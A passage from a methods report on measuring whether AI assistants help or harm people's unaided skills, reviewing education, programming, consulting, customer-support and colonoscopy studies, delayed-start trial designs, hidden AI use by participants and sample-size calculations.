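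Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, 43 from the ChatGPT group and 42 from the other. The missing students would have cancelled out the difference only if those from the ChatGPT group had scored far higher than those from the other group, for example 77% against 50%. So dropout alone is unlikely to explain the result, though it could have exaggerated it. Also, each student prepared one topic, but the test covered the whole set. Some of the difference may therefore reflect what students learned from classmates' talks or elsewhere, including from any AI they used during the 45 days.

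Barcaui also concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, and illustrates this with a steeper forgetting curve. But nobody tested the students just after they gave their talks, and Barcaui set both groups' curves to start at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have known less from the start, as the programmers in the experiment by Bergh and colleagues seem to have done.

### Why the results differ

| | Task | Time | Comparison | Unaided result |
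|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Learn a topic and write an essay | Up to 35 minutes | Same task without AI | 5.1 points higher after a week |
| Barcaui | Prepare a talk | As long as students liked, over two weeks | Same task without AI | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Rani and colleagues | Judge news items with a persuasive chatbot | Three sessions in a month | None | No significant change before using AI, 15.3% lower just after |

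Time spent on the task is probably the most important difference between the two studying trials. In the Middlebury laboratory, students had little else to do, and both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. In Brazil, students could stop when the talk was ready. Those with ChatGPT reported studying for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. Students could therefore learn more per hour with AI and still know less at the end of an assignment. Contractor and Reyes make this point and warn that their result does not mean widespread AI use will increase learning.

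Barcaui tried to separate the two effects by adjusting for study time, which cut the gap from 11 points to 6.5. This suggests that study time explains only part of the gap. However, the students reported their own hours, and the adjustment compares students who were no longer alike. A student who spent only three hours studying without ChatGPT may have been quicker or less conscientious than one who spent three hours with it.

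The students may also have used AI for different things. Contractor and Reyes classified 49% of the AI users at Middlebury as working with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 32% as getting it to do the work. Students who had AI do the work wrote essays that were 0.54 standard deviations better while they had it, but the advantage was gone a week later. Those who worked with it kept an advantage of 0.22, although that could be chance. The two groups did similarly on the delayed knowledge test, scoring 0.19 and 0.29 standard deviations above the students without AI. The students also chose how to use AI, so these figures are only weak evidence that asking for explanations leads to more learning. Barcaui did not record what students asked ChatGPT to do.

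Unlike the AI in the other two studies, Rani and colleagues' chatbot told people whether each news item was real and argued for its answer. This may correct a belief without teaching people how to check the next item. All three studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current models. A better model can explain a topic more clearly, but it can also do more of the student's work.

The delay might explain some of the disagreement, if people who learn with AI are ahead after a week but forget faster and fall behind by day 45. The advantage at Middlebury shrank from 6.7 points to 5.1, but a change that small could be chance, and the medical students who learned with AI were still well ahead after a month. Testing this explanation would require one trial with both delays. If the trial also fixed study time for some students and let others stop when they liked, it could show whether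 the results differed because of extra study time or the longer delay.

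## Measuring what people can do unaided

A well-timed test can still mislead if people remember the answers from practice or secretly ask a chatbot. In some AI studies, the unaided test has also been much less extensive than the practice before it. One team gave people two 90-minute tasks and then measured what they had learned with five short questions.

### Building the test

Test questions should be new, so that people can't answer them from memory, and as hard as those in the opening test, so that the scores are comparable. Trattner recommends preparing matched sets of questions and rotating them, so that different people get each set at different stages:

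| Participants | Opening test | Practice | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Set A | Set B | Set C |
| One third | Set B | Set C | Set A |
| One third | Set C | Set A | Set B |

If set C is hard, it lowers scores equally at every stage, so it doesn't affect the average change. But any one person's apparent improvement depends partly on which sets they got. Each practice group needs the full rotation, or one group could get an easier final test than another.

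*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) shows how to write closely matched questions for a fact-checking test. One example uses the claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who don't exercise regularly. People should accept the claim if a trial in such adults found an improvement, reject it if the trial found that they did worse, and withhold judgment if the only trial was in trained athletes. The versions have nearly the same wording but different right answers, so nobody can score well by believing or doubting everything.

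Researchers also have to decide how far the test should differ from practice. For someone who practised on health claims, Trattner counts another health claim with similar evidence as near transfer, a health claim that requires a different kind of evidence as intermediate, and a claim in another field, such as education, that calls for the same checking strategy as far transfer. An example of far transfer would be applying the sports-drink lesson to a claim that a reading app helps adults learn a second language, when the only trial was in children.

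Far transfer is hard because people seldom notice unprompted that a new case calls for a rule they already know. A test that names the rule therefore doesn't measure whether people can recognise when to use it. Researchers should include several different questions at each transfer distance, or one odd question could decide the result.

A test can also be too easy or too hard to show a difference. If the test in the spreadsheet trial had been much easier, both practice groups might have scored 95, and the 7-point difference between them would have disappeared. This is called a ceiling effect. In a floor effect, nearly everyone fails. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues found a floor effect in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* when they gave management consultants a coding task. Nobody working without AI got the whole task right, and only five people with ChatGPT did. The researchers then scored how many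 of the ten necessary steps each person had completed correctly, which separated the groups. Trying a test on a few people can reveal such problems before the trial begins.

A total score can hide whether people made mistakes or gave up, as the skipped problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments showed. A strict time limit also turns slow, correct work into failure. Researchers should therefore report accuracy, speed and abandoned questions separately.

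Trials can also ask people how likely each of their answers is to be right. One way to score these estimates is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure of a wrong answer scores 0.9² = 0.81, while someone who is 60% sure of it scores 0.36. Recognizing when they are unsure matters for people who have come to rely on AI, because they can then ask for help.

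### Switching the assistant on and off

Researchers can measure the availability effect by randomly turning the assistant on or off for each new question and comparing scores with and without it. Everyone contributes to both averages, and tiredness or improvement during the test affects both about equally. If people who practised unaided take the same test, researchers can also calculate dependence.

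Help with one question may still affect the next. A person might reuse a method the assistant has just explained, or find it harder to concentrate after being handed an answer. Comparing only people's answers to their first question avoids this, since nobody has had earlier help in the test, but it leaves just one answer per person. Trattner points out that it also measures a slightly different effect: the assistant's effect on people who have just finished practising, rather than its average effect on people who have been gaining and losing access to it.

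A study that Trattner worked on shows what goes wrong without this random switching. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to practise checking ten health claims in one of three ways. Some saw the AI's answer first, some saw the evidence and made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, and some practised with sources but no AI. The two AI groups then judged eight new claims, with the AI for the first four and without it for the last four.

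| Practice | First four claims, with AI | Last four claims, without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer first | 88.6% | 69.2% | about 19 points |
| Evidence first | 92.1% | 64.3% | about 28 points |

These gaps look like availability effects, but the unaided claims always came last. The gaps exaggerate the AI's help if people were tired by then, and understate it if people had learned something from the first four claims. Shuffling the claims kept the harder ones from collecting at the end, but it could not separate the effect of losing the AI from the effect of being later in the test.

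The evidence-first group's larger gap may not mean that it relied more on the AI. Both groups had the same order, so equal tiredness would cancel out of the comparison. But the evidence-first group had done different work beforehand, including making and revising its own judgments, so the two groups may not have been equally tired.

After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI answer. The evidence-first group had 21% lower odds of a right answer than the answer-first group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 38% lower to almost equal, so the study did not establish which kind of practice was better. It also could not show whether anyone had gained or lost skill, because each stage used its own fixed set of claims and no group went without practice.

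### What a quiz shows about programming

Researchers often measure skill with a quiz because it is quick to take and easy to mark. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, used one to test whether programmers learn less about a new tool when AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write complete solutions.

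On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations and unlikely to be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin also report it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group had not finished its programs significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

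In one pilot of Shen and Tamkin's quiz, screen recordings showed people scrolling between questions to find clues to the answers, so later versions spread the questions over several pages. Shen and Tamkin also cut the practice from five tasks to two, because with five, people using AI got through more tasks in the time available and so saw more of the concepts that the quiz covered.

The final version had 14 questions about concepts, reading code and finding errors. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code because a web search or an AI can easily fix syntax mistakes. The result is good evidence that the AI group understood less about Trio just after using it for the first time. It is much weaker evidence that they would be worse at writing a program with Trio, because programmers at work can read the documentation and test their code. Someone who can't remember how Trio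 handles errors may need only a few minutes to look it up.

The quiz is more relevant to checking code that an AI has written. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, possibly because the people without AI had dealt with more errors during practice. Their median was three, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this analysis in advance, though, and there were few questions of each type.

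They also grouped the AI users by how they used the assistant. The seven people who asked only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39%. These groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison proves little.

A fuller test would have both groups write a new program with Trio a week later, using web search but no AI. The researchers could record whether each program worked, how long it took to write and how many people gave up.

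### Consultants doing data science

Wiles and colleagues tested whether AI can help people do a job they were never trained for. In 2024 they recruited consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which employed most of the researchers. They randomly assigned the consultants to receive either access to ChatGPT and training in how to use it, or training in how to use Google and other websites that programmers use. Each consultant was given two of three data science tasks: writing code, checking statistical analyses and predicting football results. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help with them but not solve them alone.

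The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the others in coding, 20 higher in statistics and 18 higher in prediction. In coding they came close to the average of 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI. Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it, and conclude that people retained "little to no knowledge".

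The gains with ChatGPT are large and convincing, although they come from only about half the original sample. Of the 986 consultants assigned to a group, 573 started and 487 finished both tasks, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups, and the main results remained when the researchers accounted for uneven dropout.

The evidence about retained knowledge is much weaker. One of the five questions was about the chance of heads three times in a row, which many consultants presumably knew already. Only one was about writing Python, and BCG says that people who had done the coding task scored no better on it than people who had not. They may have learned no coding, or they may have learned things the question did not cover. Either way, a question on which 90 minutes of practice makes no difference can't show whether practising with AI teaches less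 than practising without it.

BCG also notes that the consultants did not know they would be tested, and that people would probably learn if they repeated the tasks and meant to learn. The test therefore measured what they picked up while trying to finish a job. Much learning at work happens this way, but the test does not show how much people could learn from ChatGPT if they tried.

Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* cites a 2026 version of the study and summarizes it more carefully, saying that the ChatGPT users afterwards "knew no more than consultants who had worked with ordinary online resources". By this account, both groups may have learned something. A better test would have given everyone another coding task, without ChatGPT. The researchers could then also have compared assisted and unaided scores directly, which they cannot do when one score comes from a long task and the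 other from a few short questions.

### Estimating ability from accuracy and speed

A short test gives a noisy measure of skill, so a person who was unlucky in the opening test will seem to improve even if they learn nothing. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, the logic-puzzle experiment that varied how many points AI help required, uses a statistical model to deal with this. Its 124 participants had to put six objects in the right order. They worked alone for about eight minutes before and after a 20-minute middle phase, in which some could give up points to have an AI reveal an object's position.

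The model treats ability as latent, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from accuracy and speed. In simplified form:

Opening accuracy = average accuracy + initial ability + chance

Opening time = average time − initial ability + chance

Change in ability = average change + a × initial ability + b × solo share + chance

Final ability = initial ability + change in ability

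The researchers put accuracy and time in the final test on common scales, so that a given amount of final ability raises accuracy as much as it lowers time. Solo share is the proportion of time in the middle phase that a person spent working before asking the AI for help. It is 100% for anyone who never asked.

Almost everyone's estimated ability rose, and it rose most among people who started low. People with a higher solo share also improved more. The estimate of b was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246, which barely excludes zero. One extra minute of solo work out of the 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% shorter times in the final test. The number of requests for help was not associated with improvement once the model adjusted for initial ability.

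However, the researchers did not randomise solo share, and people who enjoy logic puzzles may both work longer before asking for help and learn more. Chance decided only whether help was unavailable, expensive or cheap, so the fair comparison is between those three groups:

| Help in the middle phase | Increase in correct objects per minute, opening to final test | Time per puzzle in final test |
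|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

The three groups were almost equally accurate in the final test, but people who had been offered cheap help were slower. The smaller increase in their combined score could easily be due to chance, while the difference in time is harder to explain that way. Cheap help may have left people less practised, or just less inclined to hurry. In the model, slower work lowers the ability estimate in both cases, which is a good reason to publish accuracy and speed separately as well.

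The exclusions slightly weaken even this comparison. The researchers removed eight people whose self-reported AI use didn't match the computer's records, a rule that would mostly affect the groups with AI.

They also checked how well people's scores in the middle phase predicted their final unaided scores. On average, the 49 people who had used AI scored 0.22 correct objects a minute below the prediction, and the 75 who had not scored 0.15 above it. The researchers fitted one prediction line to everyone, so the errors have to balance out, and the difference between the groups is the meaningful figure. Among people with equal middle-phase scores, those who had used AI later scored about 0.37 correct objects a minute lower.

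Assisted scores therefore overstated what AI users could do on their own. The comparison was not randomised, so it does not show that AI use caused the shortfall. Still, a manager who promotes staff based on assisted work will tend to overrate the unaided skill of those who used the most help.

### Hidden AI use

All these tests depend on people working unaided when they are supposed to, and many do not. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still used it, some of them during the quiz as well as the programming. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with 250 people and found that AI use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, both websites that recruit research participants.

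The effect on the results depends on who uses AI and when. The spreadsheet trial shows how a real difference of 7 points can shrink or vanish, if those who break the rules would otherwise have scored the same as the rest of their group:

| Secret AI use | Practised with AI | Practised unaided | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 65 | −7 |
| 30% of the unaided group, during practice | 58 | 62.9 | −4.9 |
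| 30% of both groups, during the test | 65.2 | 69.5 | −4.3 |
| 35% of the AI group and 10% of the unaided group, during the test | 66.4 | 66.5 | −0.1 |

The last row is the most worrying because people who have just got used to an assistant may be the most tempted to keep using it. Contractor and Reyes found such a difference in rule-breaking among students at Middlebury.

Researchers can catch some of this by recording what people type. A long answer that arrives in a single paste probably came from somewhere else. Shen and Tamkin noticed people copying the instructions and pasting in code, then moved to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording, where they saw no forbidden AI use. The researchers in the logic-puzzle experiment excluded 14 people for repeatedly leaving the puzzle screen or similar inattention. None of these methods will reveal a phone next to the keyboard, so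 a supervised room is safer for an important test.

Xu and Malkin also tried asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste. Both measures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the quality of the answers. They recommend combining keystroke records with questions designed to catch an AI. No participant in their surveys used an AI agent that operates the browser, but these agents could make hidden use harder to spot because they can click and type like a person.

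Removing everyone who seems to have cheated can make the groups unequal, as exclusions probably did in Liu and colleagues' first experiment. Trattner recommends comparing everyone as originally assigned, separately from any analysis that excludes rule-breakers. Including everyone preserves the balance between the groups but leaves the effects of cheating in the main result, so preventing cheating is much better than correcting for it later.

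Participants without an AI assistant can also benefit from one indirectly, as when students get its advice from classmates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends considering such contact when choosing the unit of randomisation, which in a school could mean assigning whole classes instead of individual students.

A control group with "internet only" may still read AI answers without breaking any rule. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, note that search engines increasingly include AI and that AI writes a growing share of what they find. Participants in long trials can also use a chatbot at home. McCaslin and colleagues suggest restricting some search engines and websites, giving participants monitored devices, and reporting any known breaches.

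Restricting the internet makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic, because hardly anyone outside a trial searches the web without seeing AI answers. Researchers should leave the search engine unchanged and record what it showed people if they want to know what an assistant adds to today's internet. Measuring what people can do with no AI at all requires blocking AI answers or supplying a fixed set of documents. Trattner's team supplied the evidence in its final test, so the scores don't measure how well people can find evidence, which is part of checking a claim.

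## Delayed starts, staggered roll-outs and outages

The unaided tests described so far take the assistant away from people who have been using it, even if only for an hour. A delayed-start trial can avoid this because everyone eventually gets the assistant, and researchers decide only when each person starts. Employers do something similar when they introduce an AI tool a few teams at a time. An unplanned outage can then show how people work without the tool.

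### Catching up or staying behind

The idea came from a trial of tacrine, an early Alzheimer's drug, which Liu-Seifert, Andersen and colleagues (2015) describe in *A Novel Approach to Delayed-Start Analyses for Demonstrating Disease-Modifying Effects*. For six weeks, some patients took tacrine and others took a placebo. The placebo patients then switched to tacrine. After six more weeks, they scored almost the same on a test of memory and thinking as patients who had taken tacrine for all 12 weeks, so the test detected no disadvantage from starting late.

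Paul Leber, an official at the FDA, turned this into a trial design. Researchers randomly assign patients to start the drug at once or to take a placebo first and start later, and neither patients nor staff know who is in which group. As in the two-period designs described earlier, late starters should catch up if the drug only relieves symptoms and stay behind if it slows the disease. A lasting gap does not rule out symptom relief, since a drug can do both.

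Hazan and colleagues rank this design above the withdrawal trial for showing that a drug changes the course of Alzheimer's. Everyone is taking the drug at the final measurement, so no washout is needed. But McGhee and colleagues point out that early starters could end up better off even if the drug had no direct effect on the disease, because early relief might prevent the body from compensating for symptoms in harmful ways.

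### ADAGIO and LEAP

The ADAGIO trial tested two doses of rasagiline, a drug for Parkinson's disease. A dose counted as slowing the disease only if patients taking it worsened more slowly than patients on the placebo, early starters were ahead of late starters at the end, and the gap between them was not closing during the second period.

The 1 mg dose met all three. With the 2 mg dose, early starters had worsened by 3.47 points at the end and late starters by 3.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *A double-blind, delayed-start trial of rasagiline in Parkinson's disease*, Olanow, Rascol and colleagues (2009) urged caution because the two doses had given different results. A larger dose would not normally lose a benefit that a smaller one has. McGhee and colleagues suggest that the 2 mg dose may have relieved symptoms so well that it hid any effect on the disease itself.

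A committee advising the FDA voted unanimously against letting the manufacturer claim that rasagiline slows Parkinson's. Liu-Seifert and colleagues, who worked for the drug company Eli Lilly, describe two faults in the analysis. The third criterion was too easy to meet, because the 2 mg dose met it even though patients who started it late had caught up with the early starters and slightly overtaken them. The trial's researchers also left out the 15% of randomly assigned patients who had spent less than 24 weeks in the first period, which made the groups less alike.

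Liu-Seifert and colleagues propose comparing the early starters' lead at two points. Let Δ₁ be their lead just before the late starters get the drug, and Δ₂ their lead at the end. The benefit counts as lasting if researchers can show that

Δ₂ > 0.5 × Δ₁

In LEAP, a Dutch trial of levodopa, 222 patients with early Parkinson's took the drug for 80 weeks, while 223 took a placebo for 40 weeks and then levodopa for 40. These are the average changes in their impairment scores since the start, with negative numbers meaning improvement:

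| | Early start | Late start | Early starters' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 40 | −3.1 | +2.0 | 5.1 |
| Week 80 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The early starters' lead had disappeared by week 80. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.5 points behind to 1.5 points ahead, so even at the favourable end they had kept less than a third of their 5.1-point lead. *Long-Term Follow-Up of the LEAP Study* (2024) also found no difference in how the disease progressed over the next five years.

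However, 39% of the late starters began levodopa before week 40 because they needed relief from their symptoms. This made the two groups' treatment more alike and any lasting effect harder to detect. According to an NHS summary of an editorial on the trial, an analysis of patients who kept to their original treatment also found no slowing of the disease, but the trial was probably too small for firm conclusions. Another weakness of that analysis is that patients who can manage 40 weeks without treatment probably have a milder form of the disease.

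### Giving some people the assistant later

A delayed-start trial of an AI assistant would use two groups from the spreadsheet trial, both tested with AI. The early starters practised with AI and the late starters practised unaided. At the end of practice, the early starters scored 80 and the late starters 60, so Δ₁ is 20 points. Once everyone had the assistant, the early starters scored 82 and the late starters 80, so Δ₂ is 2 points. A drug researcher would conclude that the late starters had caught up and that the assistant had helped only temporarily.

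Yet the early starters' unaided skill was 58, compared with 65 for the late starters. A delayed-start trial does not detect this difference because everyone takes the final test with AI. It measures how earlier practice affects later performance with the assistant, rather than the lasting effect on unaided skill.

Comparing early and late starters while both have the assistant is still the right test for some decisions. Suppose an accounting firm wants to know whether trainees should have an assistant from their first day or do the work by hand for six months first. If they will have the assistant for the rest of their careers, the firm may care mainly about how well they work with it, and can measure that without taking the tool from anyone. If the late starters end up ahead, working by hand probably taught them something useful that early AI use did not, such as how to recognise a wrong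 total.

The final test must come late enough for the late starters to learn how to use the assistant. If they took an AI-assisted test on their first day with the tool, they might do badly just because it was new to them. Several tests over the following weeks would show when their scores stopped rising. LEAP had a similar problem, as the early starters worsened faster than the late starters between weeks 44 and 80. The researchers thought it more likely that the late starters had not yet felt levodopa's full benefit at week 44 than that the drug had sped up the disease.

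Waiting also affects how people behave. Some trainees may put off learning a task because they know the assistant will soon do it for them. Others will use a chatbot on their own phones. Those who find the work hardest have the most reason to seek outside help, just as the LEAP patients who most needed relief started levodopa early. Excluding trainees who use outside AI would leave the late group with the people who cope best alone, so researchers should keep everyone in their original groups and record outside AI use.

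*Critical appraisal of arguments for the delayed-start design* (Spineli, Jenz and colleagues, 2017) argues that the design suits treatments whose effects build up slowly. If a drug works at once, the two groups soon look the same after both have started it. An AI assistant's direct help is also immediate, so it largely cancels out of the final comparison, leaving the difference in what people learned earlier. That difference may be small. In an example based on a lung disease trial, Spineli and colleagues calculate that comparing the drug with a placebo for two years needed 147 patients in each group. If the placebo patients started the drug after one year, the trial needed 946.

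### What a strong assistant hides

A very accurate assistant can make people with different skills score almost the same. Suppose it gives the right answer to a share *a* of questions, and its user finds and corrects a share *c* of its mistakes. If the user never changes a right answer to a wrong one,

Assisted score = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

In an invented example, early starters correct 30% of the assistant's mistakes, and late starters, who first practised unaided, correct 50%.

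| Assistant's own accuracy | Early starters' score | Late starters' score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 80% | 8 points |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 4 points |
| 95% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 1 point |

People's skills are the same in every row. Only the assistant improves, so people have fewer mistakes to correct. The 2 mg dose of rasagiline may have hidden a difference between patients in a similar way.

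The smaller gap benefits an employer as long as the assistant works, because weaker skills do less damage. To find out how people would manage if it failed, researchers could test everyone without it just before the late starters get access. The early starters would lose the tool only during the test, and comparing the two groups would show the assistant's lasting effect on skill relative to active practice without it.

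### Studies that only resemble a delayed start

When a drug trial ends, the company often offers the drug to everyone and keeps following the patients, which produces early and late starters. Hazan and colleagues argue that recent extensions of this kind for the Alzheimer's drugs lecanemab and donanemab do not show that either drug changes the course of the disease. Only patients who had completed the first period took part, so the groups were no longer fully randomised. Neither study specified in advance how much of the early benefit had to remain, and both relied on comparisons with patients from outside the trial. In the donanemab study, early and late starters both worsened by about four points, which suggests that the late starters had caught up.

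Staggered roll-outs at work have similar problems. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines. The AI read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The data include 1,636 agents who got access, most of them between autumn 2020 and early 2021.

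Such a roll-out is a natural experiment, meaning that ordinary events create groups which researchers can compare. Agents needed three hours of training before they could use the AI. Only two people gave the training, and the company had paid for a limited number of licences, so colleagues in the same office started at different times. Managers chose the order rather than assigning it at random, but they reportedly tried to avoid leaving any team short-staffed, which has little to do with skill.

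The agents who got AI were already better than those who never did. They resolved 2.0 problems an hour before getting it and 2.5 afterwards, while agents who never got it resolved 1.7. The difference between 2.5 and 1.7 therefore exaggerates the AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences:

Effect = (change in agents who got AI) − (change over the same time in agents who had not)

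This cancels out any lasting difference in talent between agents. After a further adjustment for how many months each agent had worked there, AI raised output by an estimated 0.30 resolved problems an hour, or 15%. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%. The most skilled handled chats slightly faster but resolved no more problems an hour, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. If managers gave AI first to people who were about to improve anyway, the estimated effect of AI would include that improvement. In a small pilot, the company randomly assigned about half of roughly 50 agents to get the AI early, and 22 of these showed gains similar to those in the main study. This offers some reassurance, but the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group, so they compared the 22 with other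 colleagues and lost the benefit of random assignment.

### Late starters in the support team

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tracked new agents, grouped by when they got the AI. All began by resolving about 1.8 problems an hour. Agents who never had AI took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start got there in two months and passed 3 after five. A third group worked without AI for four months and received it in the fifth. They improved like the agents without AI until they received it, and then their output rose as it had for agents with AI from the start.

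In a delayed-start trial, this would suggest that the late starters were catching up and that starting early gave little lasting advantage. It could also mean that four months of ordinary work had taught them as much as AI users learned in that time. The comparison wouldn't show how well anyone could work alone, because both groups had the AI when it was made. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the term "learning curve" here because they can't tell whether agents were learning or just following suggestions.

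The comparison is also less fair than a randomised one because late starters had to stay in the job long enough to receive the AI in their fifth month, while the agents who had it from the start included people who soon left. If weaker agents were more likely to leave, the late starters would look better than they should. The researchers also had few observations beyond five months of AI use.

### When the AI stopped working

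Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages to separate the effect of learning from that of current AI help. The AI occasionally stopped giving suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle. The share of chats without suggestions, normally 30–40%, rose to almost 100%.

The researchers compared the length of chats during outages with the same agents' chats before they had AI, allowing for experience and the time of year. When the system was working, AI shortened chats by about 10–15%. During outages, chats were 15–25% shorter than before AI, though this estimate was less precise. Agents saved little or no time during outages in their first month with AI, but after three months they worked faster during outages than they had before AI. Agents who had followed the AI's suggestions most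 closely in their first month showed the largest gains, and those who had followed them least showed none.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents learned from the suggestions. This is plausible, since an agent who tries a suggested question can see how the customer responds and reuse the question later. If the AI had badly damaged agents' skills, they should have slowed down when it went down. But several other explanations could account for some or all of the gain.

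Agents get faster with experience even without AI, and anyone with three more months of AI also has three more months of practice. The researchers adjusted for this by estimating how chats change with time in the job. But they excluded agents who never got AI from this analysis, so the comparison depended on colleagues who were still waiting for it. By the time many agents had used AI for three months, few were still waiting. The adjustment also assumes that agents improve at similar rates, but managers may have chosen fast learners to get AI first.

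Oddly, chats were shortened more without AI than with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that different kinds of chats may have come in during outages. For instance, a crash at a busy hour might coincide with many simple questions. Different outages also affected agents with different amounts of experience with the AI. When the system crashed on September 10, nobody could have used the AI for more than about six weeks, because the pilot had started only in August. The apparent growth in skill between the first month and the third may partly reflect differences between early and late outages.

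Some agents may still have had AI help during the outages. An outage could affect agents who logged in after the crash but not those who had logged in before it, and the researchers identified outages as periods when many chats, though not necessarily all, lacked suggestions. Any chats with working AI would make agents appear to have kept more skill than they did.

Chat length is also a limited measure of skill. The researchers did not know whether the agent had solved the problem in each chat, so a shorter chat could mean a quicker answer or a customer who gave up. Agents could handle several customers at once, so if they took on fewer during an outage, each chat might finish sooner even if their skill had not improved.

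Even perfect measurements during an outage would cover only the first few hours without AI. Agents may remember useful phrases from that morning but forget them after a month. The outages are good evidence that agents in this job don't immediately become much slower without AI, but weaker evidence that they had become better at the job. A company could learn more by recording the problems agents solve during each outage and comparing agents who lost the AI with similar agents working at the same hour who never had it.

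### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from doctors who had AI for some examinations but not others. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined at random whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

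The detection rates mentioned earlier were 28.4% in 795 examinations before AI arrived and 22.4% in 648 examinations afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Because dates determined which examinations used AI, doctors could not reserve it for the hard cases or for the easy ones.

But patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after the introduction. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Statistical adjustment can account for measured differences, such as patients' ages, but not for everything that changed. Unlike the support-agent study, this one had no comparison group of colleagues still waiting for AI. If detection had also fallen by 4 points at similar centres without AI, for example, AI could explain only 2 points of the 6-point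 fall.

Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection, the doctors may not have lost skill. Someone used to having a computer mark suspicious spots may search less carefully without it. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built over years. Patients would be just as badly off either way, but a reminder to search carefully might solve an attention problem and would do little for lost skill. A trial could at least show whether AI was responsible by giving it to randomly chosen centres six months before the others and measuring unaided detection at all of them in the meantime.

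In 2026 Strömberg and colleagues published a study of 26,811 students in a Chinese school panel, a dataset that follows the same students over time. With a panel, researchers can compare students' results with their own earlier ones, which cancels out fixed differences in talent or family background but not changes in a student's life. If students turn to AI just as they lose interest in school, their marks may fall even if the AI does them no harm. Including more students makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

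Schools are well placed to do better because they already hold exams without AI. A school that plans to give every class an AI tutor could draw lots to decide which classes get it in September and which in January, then compare the two groups on a supervised exam in December. Students in the waiting classes might still use chatbots at home, so the comparison would measure the effect of adding the tutor to whatever AI students already use.

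## Sample size and statistical power

Assigning the AI tutor at random would stop the school from favouring particular classes, but with too few students, chance could still decide the result. The number of people a trial needs depends on its question as well as the size of the effect. For effects of the same size, a crossover trial needs 157 people to detect the AI's current help, while a four-group trial needs 3,140 to detect dependence.

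### From power to a number of people

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. With 80% power, one trial in five misses the effect. Researchers usually also accept a 5% chance of finding a significant result, in either direction, when there is no effect.

The calculations here use an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, that is 4 points, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Trattner recommends planning for the smallest effect that would matter in the delayed test, which may be much smaller than the effect researchers hope to find.

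A trial's estimate varies by chance, and its standard error measures how much. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, only about half of trials would reach significance. For 80% of trials to reach it, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

The standard error is √(V/N), where N is the total number of people and V depends on the design. Setting the effect, δ, equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for N gives

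N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ δ² ≈ 7.85 × V ÷ δ²

For an effect of 0.2, N is about 196 × V. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

The table gives V for six comparisons, assuming groups of equal size, a standard deviation of 1 for scores in every condition, and a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 between a person's scores on two occasions.

| What the trial estimates | V | V if ρ = 0.6 | Total people |
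|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting effect: two groups, one unaided test | 4 | 4 | 785 |
| The same, adjusted for an opening test | 4(1 − ρ²) | 2.56 | 503 |
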